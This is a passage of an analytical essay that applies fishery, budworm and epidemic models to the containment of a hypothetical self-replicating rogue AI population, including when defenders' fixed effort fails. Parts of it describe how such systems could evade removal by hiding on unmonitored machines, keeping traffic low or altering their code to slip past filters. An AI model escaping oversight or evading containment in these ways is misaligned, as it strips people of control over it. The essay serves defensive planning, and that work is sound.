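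The Green River Project, a study in northern New Brunswick from 1945 to 1972, popularized the two-level explanation. In this explanation, birds and parasites hold budworm at a low level for decades. Budworm escapes their control when its growth rate rises enough, after either several warm, dry summers or a heavy crop of male fir cones, which are good food for young larvae. Moths from the first outbreaks then spread to nearby forests and raise budworm numbers there above the threshold too.

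The entomologist T. Royama reanalysed the Green River data in *Population Dynamics of the Spruce Budworm Choristoneura Fumiferana* (1984) and concluded that budworm in New Brunswick had been oscillating for two centuries with an average period of about 35 years, and that local populations across the province tended to rise and fall together.

Pureswaran and colleagues list three problems with the two-level explanation. First, the data show no long period in which budworm numbers fluctuated around a low level. On an ordinary scale the numbers appear to stay low for years, but on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as one from 100 to 200, they keep changing. Second, neither weather nor the loss of foliage seems to have a strong or consistent enough effect to start and end outbreaks. Third, outbreaks come at fairly regular intervals, which the two-level explanation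 can account for only if their triggers are regular too.

Royama's alternative explains budworm outbreaks without a trigger. When budworm is scarce, its natural enemies, mainly parasitic insects, slowly decline until budworm can increase again. The enemies recover late but eventually drive budworm back down. The budworm population's growth therefore depends on its numbers in the previous year as well as the current one, and Royama showed that a simple model with this delay can produce cycles as long as those in the forest. Regional weather and migrating moths synchronize the local cycles.

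Studies of the 1980s outbreak supported Royama's main claim that natural enemies drive the cycle, although in Ontario the loss of foliage also mattered. Researchers in Quebec then tested one prediction of this claim, that if enemies decline while budworm is scarce, larvae should be safer just before an outbreak. From 1992 to 2015 they placed larvae in forests with little or no wild budworm and recorded how many died from parasites. Deaths remained extremely high even as the new outbreak was building.

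That result counts against Royama's explanation of how outbreaks start and fits the older idea that enemies strongly limit a small population. It still doesn't show that the population has two stable levels. Pureswaran and colleagues report almost no field data on the transition from scarcity to outbreak, where the two explanations differ most, and find no consensus.

Better data will be hard to get. *Process Models, Equilibrium Structures, and Population Dynamics* (Clark and Holling, 1979) used budworm to discuss the difficulties of testing this sort of theory. *Analysis of Spruce Bud Worm Outbreak Cycles in New Brunswick, Canada* (Royama, MacKinnon and colleagues, 2005) used data from a long survey that began in 1952 as part of the insecticide programme and was not designed to answer ecological questions.

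Foresters have had to choose a strategy anyway. If there are two levels, they should treat the first hot spots before moths spread from them. If Royama is right, early treatment is pointless because budworm is also rising in the surrounding forest, and moths from there will soon replace the ones the spray killed. It then makes more sense to spray only valuable trees and wait for the outbreak to end. Foresters have mostly done this, and Pureswaran and colleagues consider it the better-supported strategy. In 2016, however, researchers in Atlantic Canada were testing early treatment of hot spots.

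The dispute matters less for a programme with fixed effort. In the model by Ludwig and colleagues, the number of birds doesn't depend on how much budworm there is, just as a fixed budget pays for the same staff whatever the size of the population. If the staff's removals follow the S-shaped curve and K is large enough compared with A, the jump follows mathematically, whether or not it happens to budworm in New Brunswick. Royama's cycle requires enemies that decline when their prey is scarce, and the closest equivalent in a removal programme is a government that cuts the budget whenever the problem seems to have gone away.

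### Would removing rogue AI follow this curve?

Nobody has measured how removals would vary with the size of a rogue AI population, so the case for an S-shaped curve rests on how defenders would probably search. They would find the conspicuous systems first, leaving those that generate little traffic or run on machines whose owners never check them.

Each captured system may also reveal addresses, payment accounts or habits that lead investigators to others, so a team that catches one system a year has little to go on. Like birds with other food, security staff have other threats to deal with and may stop looking for something they rarely see. When the population is large, the number of analysts, or the time hosting companies take to act on a report, would limit how fast systems can be removed.

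As the number of poorly monitored machines grows, like the forest, defenders have more places to search, which could raise A. They could then lose control with the same budget even if AI systems did not get any better at multiplying.

But well-hidden survivors alone are not enough to produce the full effect. Suppose defenders remove easily found systems at a rate of 0.5 per month and well-hidden ones at 0.05. As the easily found systems disappear, the average removal rate falls towards a floor of 0.05, so the population still dies out if r is below 0.05. Under the S-shaped curve, a survivor's risk of removal keeps falling as the population shrinks, so there is no such floor. Defenders may be able to maintain one by keeping a dedicated team searching even when there is almost nothing to find.

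Some removal methods would not follow the curve. If a cloud company cancels every stolen credential at once, or an automatic filter checks all traffic, the share defenders remove doesn't depend on how many systems are running. The fixed-share model then fits better, at least until the systems adapt. And if all the systems rely on one server or one payment account, finding one may expose the rest, which would make a small population easier to eliminate than a large one.

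Small populations may also have trouble growing. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, cooperating agents are more likely to succeed as their number rises, which also creates a critical size. That critical size comes from the agents' need for one another, while the one in the budworm model comes from the defenders' ceiling. A budworm population below its critical size persists at the low level instead of dying out. Budworm may face a similar handicap, since Pureswaran and colleagues describe experiments in which males had difficulty finding females when moths were scarce.

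When few members are left, hiding therefore helps the population survive, while a need for cooperation makes survival harder. If a few isolated systems would lose members faster than they added them even without defenders, for instance because their computing budgets ran out, they would die out however well they hid. If a single system can multiply on its own, defenders lose this advantage, and poor detection could leave a small population in place until r rises far enough for it to outgrow removal.

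## The control reproduction number and limits on capacity

Epidemiologists usually describe an outbreak by how many new cases each case causes. This number crosses 1 exactly when the growth rate r crosses the removal rate h. But it is easy to misread, because it can be below 1 while an outbreak is out of control.

### From rates to a ratio

The basic reproduction number, R_0, is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else can catch the disease. *Reproduction numbers and sub-threshold endemic equilibria for compartmental models of disease transmission* (van den Driessche and Watmough, 2002) proves that, for a broad class of models, a few cases die out when R_0 is below 1 and can start an epidemic when it is above 1. In the simplest models, R_0 is the rate at which an infected person infects others multiplied by the average length of an infection.

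Suppose an infected person infects β others per day, and people recover at a rate γ per day, so that an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. Then R_0 = β/γ. If health workers also find and isolate infected people at a rate h, the average time in which someone can infect others falls to 1/(γ + h). The control reproduction number is therefore

R_c = β / (γ + h)

Isolation brings R_c below 1 only if it cuts the average infectious time to less than 1/R_0 of its natural length. *Reproduction numbers of infectious disease models* (van den Driessche, 2017) includes R_0 estimates of 1.51 for Ebola in Guinea in 2014 and 14.5 for measles in Ghana in the 1960s. By this formula, isolation would have to shorten the infectious time by at least 34% for Ebola and 93% for measles.

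In the invented rogue AI population from the first section, each system adds others at a rate β of 0.02 per day, and the rate of ordinary losses, γ, is 0.005 per day. With h at 0.05, R_c is 0.36. It rises to 0.73 when the success rate doubles, and to 1.45 when attempts also take half as long.

### The harvest equation under other names

Suppose that M people can catch the disease, N of them currently have it, and anyone who recovers or leaves isolation can catch it again straight away. A share N/M of an infected person's contacts already have the disease, so

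dN/dt = βN(1 − N/M) − γN − hN

Epidemiologists call this an SIS model, for susceptible, infected, susceptible. Collecting the terms gives

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − hN, with r = β − γ and K = M(1 − γ/β)

This is logistic growth with a fixed share removed, the equation fisheries scientists use for constant fishing effort. R_c is above 1 exactly when r is above h. The level where the population settles, K(1 − h/r), becomes M(1 − 1/R_c).

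Here a higher β raises both r and the carrying capacity K, whereas in the fisheries examples only r rose. With γ at 0.1 per day, increasing β from 0.2 to 0.3 doubles r from 0.1 to 0.2 and raises K from 50% to 67% of the people at risk.

The match is exact only for diseases that people can catch repeatedly. If recovery brings lasting immunity, as in van den Driessche's simple influenza model, the threshold is the same, but the epidemic ends for lack of people to infect instead of settling at a steady level.

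### When transmission rises by half

In a city of 100,000 people with γ = 0.1, h = 0.15 and β = 0.2 per day, R_0 is 2 and R_c is 0.8, so a small outbreak halves about every 14 days.

If β rises by 50% to 0.3, as it might with a more transmissible variant, R_c becomes 1.2. Cases double about every 14 days at first, and eventually 17% of the city is infected at any one time. The extra removal the city needs depends on what it wants to restore.

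| Aim | Removal rate h needed (per day) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the growth (R_c = 1) | 0.20 | 33% |
| Make cases halve every 14 days again | 0.25 | 67% |
| Bring R_c back to 0.8 | 0.275 | 83% |

Bringing R_c back to 0.8 after a 50% rise in β takes 83% more isolation. The total rate at which people stop being infectious has to rise by half, from 0.25 to 0.375. Natural recovery stays at 0.1, so the whole increase has to come from isolation, which rises from 0.15 to 0.275. If nobody recovered naturally, 50% more isolation would be enough.

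If health workers restore R_c to 0.8, cases decline faster than before, halving in about nine days, because each infectious period is now shorter. A programme that tracks only R_c could therefore add more removal than it needs to keep the old pace of decline. For this reason, the rest of the calculation for a rising growth rate uses r and h.

### A ceiling on removals

In the earlier example with β = 0.2, R_c is 0.8. If health workers can isolate at most 15 people a day, they reach that limit when 100 people are infected. Above 100, isolation works like a fixed quota of 15 people a day.

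| People infected | Isolated per day | Removal rate h (per day) | New cases per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| 150 | 15 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 15 | 0.05 | 1.3 |
| 1,500 | 15 | 0.01 | 1.8 |

R_c is still 0.8, because it is defined for one case in a city where almost nobody is infected. But an outbreak of more than about 150 cases now grows. An outbreak that starts at 140 cases falls to 100 in about 16 days, while one that starts at 160 reaches 1,000 in about 45 days and ends with nearly half the city infected.

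Acting early requires far fewer isolations. At 300 cases, just over 30 a day would make the outbreak shrink. At the final level, it takes more than rK/4, or 1,250 a day, which is over 80 times the capacity that failed.

If β gradually rises from 0.2 to 0.25, R_c rises from 0.8 to 1 and the critical size falls from 150 cases to 100. With limited capacity, a very small further rise then leads to a much larger outbreak. At an R_c of 1.01, a city with unlimited capacity ends up with about 1,000 people infected, while the city that can isolate 15 a day ends up with about 60,000.

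Bringing R_c back below 1 does not end such an outbreak either. If capacity stays at 15 a day, the city would have to cut β to about 0.108, where R_c is 0.43, for outbreaks of every size to die out.

### Backward bifurcation

When removal has no ceiling, the lasting level of infection rises gradually from zero as R_c passes 1. This is called a forward bifurcation. In a backward bifurcation, the disease can either persist or die out when R_c is somewhat below 1, depending on how many people are infected at the start. Van den Driessche and Watmough warn that in this second case infections increase catastrophically once the reproduction number passes 1.

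In *Analysis of SIR epidemic models with nonlinear incidence rate and treatment*, Hu, Ma and Ruan (2012) trace the interest in models with limited capacity to Beijing's experience in 2003, when the city had to build a separate hospital for SARS patients because its health system could not cope. W. Wang and Ruan first tried a model with a fixed quota of treated patients. In 2006 Wang replaced this with a rule under which doctors treat a fixed share of patients until they reach capacity, and a constant number after that. Wang found a backward bifurcation when capacity was low.

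Zhang and Liu (2007), in *Dynamics of an SIS epidemic model with general incidence rate and treatment*, applied Wang's rule to a disease without lasting immunity. If the disease kills nobody, their model reduces to a single equation with a quadratic growth term and a ceiling on treatment, as in the city above. In their example, the disease causes a few deaths in a population of about 1,000, and doctors can treat at most 40 people per unit of time. The reproduction number is 0.63. They call it R_0, but it already accounts for treatment, so it corresponds to R_c here. Solving their equations gives a critical size of about 116 infected people and a lasting level of about 500.

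Hu and colleagues get a similar result at a reproduction number of 0.50, which also accounts for treatment. In their model, infection can persist if doctors can treat less than about 0.06% of the population per day. This shows that the effect is mathematically possible but gives little evidence of how common it is, because their parameters give healthy people an average life of five days.

The effect of limited capacity depends on how small the capacity is. *Backward bifurcation of a disease-severity-structured epidemic model with treatment* (Gion and Saito, 2021) models a disease in which only severe cases need treatment, and these cases infect others only when there is no room to treat them. The population is about 250 when R_0 is 1. With room for 40 severe cases, infection rises smoothly as R_0 passes 1. With room for 10, it still begins smoothly but jumps to a higher level when R_0 reaches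 about 1.29. With room for four, a lasting outbreak is possible from an R_0 of about 0.92.

*Emerging infectious disease dynamics with compliance and isolation resource constraints* (Li, Wang and Liu, 2025) presents a more detailed model, with a population of about 165,000. Infected people wait about three days for a test result, after which 70% are willing to isolate. Isolation slows down gradually as more people wait for it, rather than hitting a hard ceiling.

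| Isolation capacity (places) | Values below 1 at which an outbreak can last |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | none |
| 5,000 | none |
| 1,250 | none |
| 667 | 0.80 to 1 |
| 67 | 0.47 to 1 |

With 5,000 places, infection dies out below 1, but between about 1.18 and 2.02 it returns in waves instead of settling.

The thresholds in this table need some caution. The published results fit a death rate of 0.0107 per day, which means the average person stays in the population for only about three months, although the paper lists that figure as a yearly rate. The model also has no natural recovery for people who are waiting to isolate, so once isolation places run out, these people remain infectious until they give up waiting or die. This exaggerates how far the control reproduction number can fall below 1 while an outbreak persists.

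The missing recovery may also explain the paper's most surprising finding, that greater willingness to isolate can increase infections when places are very scarce. In the model, people who refuse to isolate eventually recover, but willing people do not recover while they queue for a place, although real patients would.

A ceiling on removal produces two possible outcomes in models that differ in most other respects. Wan and Cui modelled limited hospital beds and concluded that health planners need a second threshold below 1 to tell whether a disease will persist.

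A backward bifurcation can also arise without a capacity limit. *The minimum effort required to eradicate infections in models with backward bifurcation* (Safan, Heesterbeek and Dietz, 2006) studies a disease that leaves people more susceptible than they were before their first infection. If susceptibility rises enough, reducing the reproduction number to just below 1 doesn't eradicate the disease. The paper derives the minimum effort needed to eradicate it.

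Van den Driessche and Watmough's general test for backward bifurcation applies only to tiny outbreaks near a reproduction number of 1. Under Wang's rule, doctors treat a fixed share of patients in a tiny outbreak, so the test finds an ordinary forward bifurcation and misses the high level of infection. To find such a ceiling, defenders have to examine caseloads beyond what their staff can handle.

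### Contact tracing with limited staff

*The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate* (Contreras, Dehning and colleagues, 2021) models such a ceiling for COVID-19 in a country of 80 million, based on Germany. The model divides infected people into a hidden pool, whose members mix like everyone else, and a traced pool, whose members isolate. A hidden case infects 1.8 others on average and a traced case 0.36. Testing and contact tracing move people from the hidden pool to the traced one.

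The model assumes that some cases escape notice because 15% of infected people have no symptoms, 20% of the others avoid being tested, and tracers reach only 66% of the contacts of each person who tests positive. It also assumes that 15 infections arrive from abroad every day, so the country can suppress the virus but not eradicate it.

With these values, testing and tracing keep case numbers stable as long as each hidden case infects fewer than 1.89 others. The safety margin above 1.8 is only 5%. Given the uncertainty in the inputs, the limit could be between 1.42 and 2.70. If tracers reach only 33% of contacts, infections keep growing even at 1.8.

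Contreras and colleagues then limited the number of contacts that tracers can handle per day and added 4,000 hidden infections, most of them within a week, as when many people return from holiday. With everything else the same, tracers who reached their limit at 718 newly detected cases a day brought the outbreak back under control, while those who reached it at 470 lost control.

Control could also fail without any influx. When each hidden case infected 2.0 others instead of 1.8, an 11% increase, detected cases rose slowly until they reached the tracing limit, then rose steeply after about day 100.

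These results come from simulations with an assumed tracing limit, not from observations of a tracing system that failed. The model may be too optimistic because it assumes that tracers at their limit keep handling the maximum number of contacts on time. Contreras and colleagues expect overloaded tracers to fall behind by more than the four days that typically separate one infection from the next, a delay that makes tracing useless. If real tracers also slow down, they will make fewer useful removals as cases rise, and the loss of control would be more abrupt.

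In another respect, this system degrades less than the one in the city that could isolate only 15 people a day. People with symptoms still get tested after tracers reach their limit, so part of the removal rate remains.

### How fast responders have to act

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, leave much less time for a response. In 2001 the Code-Red worm very quickly infected hundreds of thousands of internet hosts, and people had to find and repair each one. Moore, Shannon and colleagues asked how well any containment system could work against such worms in *Internet Quarantine* (2003). They described containment systems by their reaction time, strategy and deployment.

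Heidemann's (2006) lecture slides on the paper *Internet Quarantine* distinguish two automated strategies. Blacklisting means finding infected machines and cutting each one off. Content filtering means finding a signature that identifies the worm and blocking everything that carries it.

Suppose each infected machine infects two others per hour, a hypothetical rate, while there are plenty of vulnerable machines. Under blacklisting, defenders cut off each machine some time after it is infected. If that delay is 20 minutes, the machine infects 0.67 others on average, so the worm dies out. If it is 45 minutes, the machine infects 1.5 others, so the worm spreads. To contain the worm, defenders must cut off each machine less than half an hour after it is infected, even when few machines are infected.

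A content filter has only one delay, the time from the start of the outbreak until the filter is in place. Once every network has installed it, all further spread stops. Defenders can therefore take hours rather than minutes, but each additional hour multiplies the number of infected machines by more than seven. One infected machine becomes about 400 after three hours and about 22,000 after five.

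If the worm spreads twice as fast, defenders have half as much time under either strategy. The blacklisting deadline falls to 15 minutes, and they have an hour and a half to install the filter before 400 machines are infected. If worms keep getting faster, a response team whose procedures take a fixed number of hours will eventually be too slow, even if it has no backlog.

Filtering also requires some constant part of the program for the filter to match. A program that alters its code as it spreads could get past the filter, and defenders would then have to cut off machines one at a time, which has a much shorter deadline.

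### What R_c leaves out

R_c is the average number of new cases each case causes, so it doesn't measure how fast an outbreak grows. In the city with β = 0.3 and an R_c of 1.2, cases double every 14 days. If infected people first go through a latent period averaging ten days, during which they cannot infect anyone, R_c remains 1.2 but the doubling time rises to about 50 days. A defender who knows only R_c can tell that the outbreak will grow, but not whether there are weeks or months to respond.

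The formula β/(γ + h) also treats an infected person as equally infectious, and equally easy to find, throughout the infection. Van den Driessche and Watmough similarly assume in their general model that rates do not depend on how long someone has been in a given stage of infection. With COVID-19, people could infect others before they had symptoms. If most transmission happens in the first two days and health workers isolate people on the fourth day, isolation prevents little transmission, whatever value the formula gives.

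Averages can also be misleading when some people have many more contacts than others. Van den Driessche gives a formula for a sexually transmitted disease in which people with more partners are both more likely to catch it and more likely to pass it on. The reproduction number is the average number of people each person would infect, plus the ratio of the variance to that average. If 90% of people would each infect 0.5 others and 10% would each infect 3.5, the average is 0.8, so defenders who relied on it would expect the disease to die out. But the reproduction number is 1.8, so the disease can spread.

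What happens to the first few cases depends on chance. If infection and removal occur at random at constant rates, an outbreak that starts with one case dies out with probability 1/R_c when R_c is above 1. At an R_c of 1.2, five out of six such outbreaks die out without any extra effort. With ten separate introductions, the probability that all of them die out is only 16%.

An outbreak can also reach the capacity limit by chance when R_c is below 1. In the city where health workers reach their limit at 100 cases, a single introduced case has less than a one in a billion chance of leading to an outbreak of that size when R_c is 0.8, and about a one in 320 chance when R_c is 0.98.

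## How long fixed effort lasts as the growth rate rises

Defenders who remove members four times as fast as a small population adds them can hold it down indefinitely on the same budget, as long as the growth rate r stays constant. If r keeps doubling, growth will catch up with removal after two doublings, and defenders can work out in advance when that will happen.

### The time to failure

Let r_0 be the growth rate today and D the time in which r doubles. After a time t,

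r = r_0 × 2^(t/D)

The removal rate h stays fixed, so defenders lose control when r reaches h. That happens after a time

T = D × log2(h/r_0)

The ratio h/r_0 is the safety margin, and its base-2 logarithm is the number of times the growth rate can double before it equals h. With a margin of 4, the growth rate can double twice, so the effort lasts 2D. The table gives T in months.

| Safety margin h/r_0 | D = 4 months | D = 7 months | D = 12 months |
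|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 14 | 24 |
| 10 | 13 | 23 | 40 |

Doubling the effort extends control by D, whatever the margin was before. The first doubling may take little extra effort, but each later one requires twice as much as the last and adds the same number of months. To last five years with D at 12 months, defenders need a margin of 32. With D at four months, they need a margin of about 33,000, which no programme could sustain.

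If r_0 is twice the estimate, the effort fails one D early, however large the margin. An error in D matters more as the margin grows, because it changes the time to failure by a fixed proportion. If D is four months instead of the estimated seven, the effort lasts 57% as long as expected, so a programme with a margin of 10 fails ten months early.

The formula assumes that r itself doubles. In the earlier rogue AI example, r grew by a larger factor than the additions because ordinary losses stayed the same, so the effort fails sooner. Suppose each member adds 0.15 others a month and ordinary losses are 0.05, so r_0 is 0.1. If h is 0.4 and r doubles every four months, the effort lasts eight months. If instead the additions double every four months and the losses stay the same, the effort lasts 6.3 months, because r reaches 0.4 when the additions reach 0.45.

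Better AI models may also lower the critical size of a rogue AI population whose members help one another, so Crawley and Tanaka recommend re-estimating that size for each new model generation.

### The count is lowest when the balance turns

Take a population of 1,000 with r_0 = 0.1 and h = 0.4 per month, and let r double every four months. As long as the population is far below its carrying capacity, it changes at the rate (r − h)N. Adding up the changes from the start gives

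N(t) = N(0) × exp[(r_0 D / ln 2) × (2^(t/D) − 1) − ht]

| Month | Growth rate r | r − h | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 360 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0 | 230 |
| 12 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 467 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 9,550 |

Defenders lose control at month 8, when the population has fallen to 23% of its starting size. The population returns to its starting size near month 13.5, and by about month 16 it is more than nine times that size.

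The population is always lowest when r overtakes h. The turn is hard to see on a chart because the population stays between 230 and 239 from month 7 to month 9. Someone reviewing the budget at month 12 would find the population at less than half its starting size, although r was already twice h.

The number of new members per month starts rising again before the total does. It falls from 100 at the start to about 71 shortly before month 5, then climbs back to 92 by month 8. Defenders who can tell when each captured member joined the population could therefore see the change about three months before it appears in the total.

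If defenders wait until the population is back at its old size, at month 12, they need more than twice their original effort to make it shrink again. By month 16, they need more than four times their original effort, and the population is 20 times as large as at month 12.

If the defenders had doubled their effort at the start, to h = 0.8, they would have kept control for only four more months, until month 12 instead of month 8. But the population would have fallen to about four members, compared with 230 at h = 0.4, so few that the last ones may disappear by chance. If additions and removals happen at random and there are no other losses, the chance of removing every member at h = 0.8 is close to 50% for a starting population of 1,000 and about 93% for one of 100. At h = 0.4, a population of either size is almost certain to survive.

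A short burst of heavy removal can succeed where a moderate effort only postpones failure, as long as no new members arrive from outside. If they arrive steadily, defenders gain little beyond the extra D.

### If r rises steadily or levels off

Assuming that r keeps doubling forever is extreme. In the example, r would reach about 51 per month after three years, and the population would then double every ten hours. Two milder assumptions give very different answers. In one, r rises by the same amount each month. In the other, r follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling, because each addition takes a minimum time or the easy targets run out.

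The table shows when fixed effort fails if r starts at 0.1 per month and doubles every four months, rises by 0.025 each month, or levels off at 0.6. (The S-shaped curve starts with nearly the same proportional growth as the doubling one.)

| Removal rate h (per month) | r doubles every 4 months | r rises by 0.025 a month | r levels off at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | month 8 | month 12 | month 13 |
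| 0.8 | month 12 | month 28 | never |
| 1.6 | month 16 | month 60 | never |

If r rises steadily by c per month, the time to failure is (h − r_0)/c months, so doubling the effort h more than doubles the time. The population shrinks until r reaches h, then grows back to its starting size at exactly twice the time to failure. If r levels off, any fixed h above its ceiling will keep the population shrinking permanently.

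Defenders have to choose h before they know which of these paths r will follow. After four months, r is 0.20 under both the doubling and the steady rise, and 0.17 on the S-shaped curve. Few programmes could measure the growth rate of a hidden population well enough to tell the three paths apart. By month 8, r is 0.40 under the doubling, 0.30 under the steady rise and 0.27 on the S-shaped curve, and a programme with h = 0.4 has just lost control if r is doubling.

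### When a change is too fast to follow

In all these cases defenders lose control because r passes a fixed threshold. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) describes another way for a system to fail, called rate-induced tipping, and demonstrates it in a simple climate model. As outside conditions change, the state in which a system would settle moves. The system follows closely if that state moves slowly, but if it moves too fast, the system falls so far behind that nothing pulls it back, even though a stable state existed at every moment.

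In the simplest model, suppose the stable state moves by 20 units a month and the system closes the gap at a rate of 0.1 per month. The gap settles at 20/0.1 = 200 units. If the system is pulled back only from distances of up to 250 units, it keeps up. If the stable state moves by 30 units a month, the gap grows toward 300 units, and the system escapes when the gap passes 250.

This arithmetic can be far too optimistic, because the pull usually weakens well before it ends. In one example that Ashwin and colleagues solve exactly, the highest speed the system can follow is a quarter of what the arithmetic gives.

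Unlike a programme with fixed effort, one that adjusts its removal rate, h, to follow the growth rate, r, can fail by adjusting too slowly. Suppose defenders aim for a removal rate of twice r, but hiring and training take time, so they close the gap between h and this target at a rate of 0.1 per month. Initially, r = 0.1 and h = 0.2. If r stopped rising at any point, h would settle at twice r and the population would shrink. But r eventually overtakes h if its doubling time, D, is shorter than 6.9 months. If r doubles every four months, it overtakes h in less than six months. If r doubles every 12 months, h stays at least 27% above it indefinitely.

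Slowing the rise in r, so that D lengthens from four months to eight, therefore doubles the time to failure under fixed effort. In this example, the same change keeps the adaptive programme from ever failing.

If r later stops rising, an adaptive programme that fell behind will catch up and regain control, unless there is a ceiling on removals. With a ceiling, the population may already have passed its critical size, in which case the programme cannot regain control even after r stops rising.

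### How fast the coronavirus improved

COVID-19 is the best-documented case of a growth rate that rose while governments tried to hold a population down. New variants raised the growth rate, r, in steps, and countries responded with measures they had already used against earlier variants.

*Threshold conditions for curbing COVID-19 with a dynamic zero-case policy* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives benchmark R_0 values that can be used to estimate D roughly: 3 for the original virus, 6 for Delta and 8 for Omicron. China's outbreaks of the three began in January 2020, May 2021 and January 2022. If the length of an infection stays the same, r is proportional to R_0 − 1, so it rose by a factor of 3.5 in two years, doubling about every 13 months. The paper also fits an R_0 of 3.82 to the first outbreak in Wuhan, which would make D about 18 months.

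Two jumps are weak evidence for a trend, and the benchmarks are round numbers. The steps also matter because a safety margin can stay the same for a year and then disappear within weeks when a new variant arrives, whereas under smooth growth it would shrink a little every month.

### Alpha in England

The Alpha variant spread through England in the autumn of 2020. Davies, Abbott and colleagues (2021) found in *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 in England* that its growth rate was 0.104 per day higher than that of the previously dominant variant. If 5.5 days separate one infection from the next, that difference raises the reproduction number by 77%. Their estimates from other methods and data ranged from 43% to 90%. Other researchers' estimates range from 29% to 130%, according to *Introduction and transmission of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7, Alpha variant,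 in Denmark*.

Suppose a lockdown makes the older variants shrink by 0.04 per day. With that advantage, Alpha grows by 0.064 per day under the same lockdown. If Alpha causes 5% of infections at the start, total infections fall by 40% over the first 24 days, then return to their starting level by day 44. In the rogue AI example, a falling total hid the fast-growing variant in the same way.

*Genomic reconstruction of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Vöhringer, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) shows that Alpha grew during the November 2020 lockdown while other lineages declined. This is strong evidence against fatigue as the main explanation, because if people had grown tired of the rules, the older variants should have spread more easily too.

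Alpha could still have spread faster just because it happened to start where people met more often. Davies and colleagues checked this with mobile phone data and surveys of social contacts, and found no substantial difference between regions with much Alpha and regions with little. A Danish study of more than 5,000 households, *Increased transmissibility of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 by age and viral load*, compared variants within households, where lockdown rules matter less. When the first person infected in a household had Alpha, 38% of the others caught it, compared with 27% for other variants.

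Davies and colleagues investigated why Alpha spread faster by fitting five versions of an epidemic model to data on deaths, hospital patients and tests. The version with higher transmissibility fitted best. The versions in which Alpha evaded existing immunity, or in which each infection led to the next more quickly, fitted poorly. A shorter time between infections would have been good news, because it can speed up growth without a higher reproduction number. But it also implied that Alpha's share should fall under the strict measures of late December, when infections were declining, because such a variant also declines faster. A longer infectious period remained possible, and when Davies and colleagues combined all five explanations in one model, they could not single one out from the data.

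England got Alpha under control with a third lockdown in January 2021. *Changes in symptomatology, reinfection, and transmissibility associated with the SARS-CoV-2 variant B.1.1.7* estimates that the reproduction number fell to about 0.8 in the three regions where Alpha dominated. That is within the range of 0.7 to 0.9 estimated for the first lockdown, before Alpha existed. The study suggests that people may have followed the rules more closely than before, which would have helped England keep control, or that Alpha's true transmission advantage was at the low end of the estimates.

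### Delta in New Zealand

New Zealand aimed to eradicate COVID-19 within its borders, which its government called elimination. It had eliminated three outbreaks with a system of four alert levels, according to *Modelling Aotearoa New Zealand's COVID-19 protection framework*. On 17 August 2021 health officials found a case of Delta in Auckland, and the whole country went into Level 4, the strictest, the same day. Seven weeks later the government switched from elimination to suppression.

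Jelley, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Genomic epidemiology of Delta SARS-CoV-2 during transition from elimination to suppression*, estimated the reproduction number from virus genomes. The number fell quickly after the first cases and then stayed around 1, whereas lockdown had pushed it close to zero in the first wave of 2020.

Delta's higher transmissibility alone could account for much of that difference. Jelley and colleagues cite estimates that Delta was 40% to 60% more transmissible than Alpha. Alpha was already 43% to 90% more transmissible than the variants before it, which makes Delta two to three times as transmissible as those earlier variants. A lockdown that held them to a reproduction number of 0.4 would hold Delta to between 0.8 and 1.2.

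Even at the favourable end of that range, elimination becomes very slow. With five days between successive infections, an outbreak falls from 100 new cases to one in about a month at a reproduction number of 0.5, but takes seven months at 0.9. Small gaps in detection matter more over a longer period. Jelley and colleagues saw groups of related infections vanish from the records for weeks and then reappear, so the virus had been spreading undetected. *The End of the Elimination Strategy* also cites the pace of case detection, contact tracing and isolation as a cause.

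It is harder to tell whether Delta spread too fast for Level 4 to contain. *Robust uncertainty quantification in popular estimators of the instantaneous reproduction number*, which uses the Auckland outbreak as a test case, describes a peak in late August, a decline, and a second peak in mid-November. Auckland moved down to Level 3 on 21 September and eased its rules further on 5 October, according to the timeline in *Real-time estimation of the effective reproduction number of SARS-CoV-2*. So cases fell during part of Level 4 and reached their highest point after the government had loosened the rules. Level 4 was probably just strict enough to reduce Delta cases, and easing the rules let them rise again.

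Immunity worked in the opposite direction. At the start, only 38% of eligible people had received at least one vaccine dose and very few people had ever been infected, so Delta's ability to evade immunity can hardly have mattered. In the Auckland region, the share of people over 12 with two doses then rose from 20% in mid-August to 91% by mid-January (*Using mechanistic model-based inference to understand and project epidemic dynamics*). Without those vaccinations, the second peak would presumably have been higher.

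Vaccination also left the government with less to gain from elimination, which had been a way to protect people until they could be vaccinated. By October, people were being vaccinated quickly. None of these studies measures how closely people in Auckland followed the rules, so fatigue may also have contributed.

### Omicron in China

China had the largest removal programme. Under its zero-COVID policy, authorities locked down cities, tested whole populations every few days and moved infected people and their contacts into quarantine centres. Tang and colleagues studied 101 outbreaks up to the end of May 2022. Clearing an outbreak took an average of 31 days for the original virus or Alpha, 23 days for Delta and 45 days for Omicron.

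Delta outbreaks took less time to contain than those of earlier variants, which shows that effort was not fixed. The authorities had learned to respond faster, and most people had been vaccinated by the later outbreaks. With Omicron, containment took longer again.

To find out how much further the authorities could reduce transmission, Tang and colleagues compared the control reproduction number R_c during each outbreak's growth to its value after the authorities tightened their measures. In the Omicron outbreaks they examined, R_c started between 2.14 and 3.70, so the authorities had to cut it by 53% to 73% to stop the growth. Authorities in six regions cut it by 77% to 85%.

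By the same estimate, the most they could achieve was about 89%. That assumes they find people after two days of infectiousness instead of six and cut contacts by another two-thirds. Any further cut would leave people with fewer contacts than the average Chinese family has members. The 89% figure depends on assumed contact numbers, but a lockdown cannot separate people from their households, so at some point more effort no longer raises h.

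Working close to that limit was difficult in Shanghai. The authorities tightened their measures in four steps over 44 days before cases stopped growing, by which time the city was reporting more than 27,000 cases a day. They eventually cleared the outbreak, so r had not permanently overtaken h by the spring of 2022.

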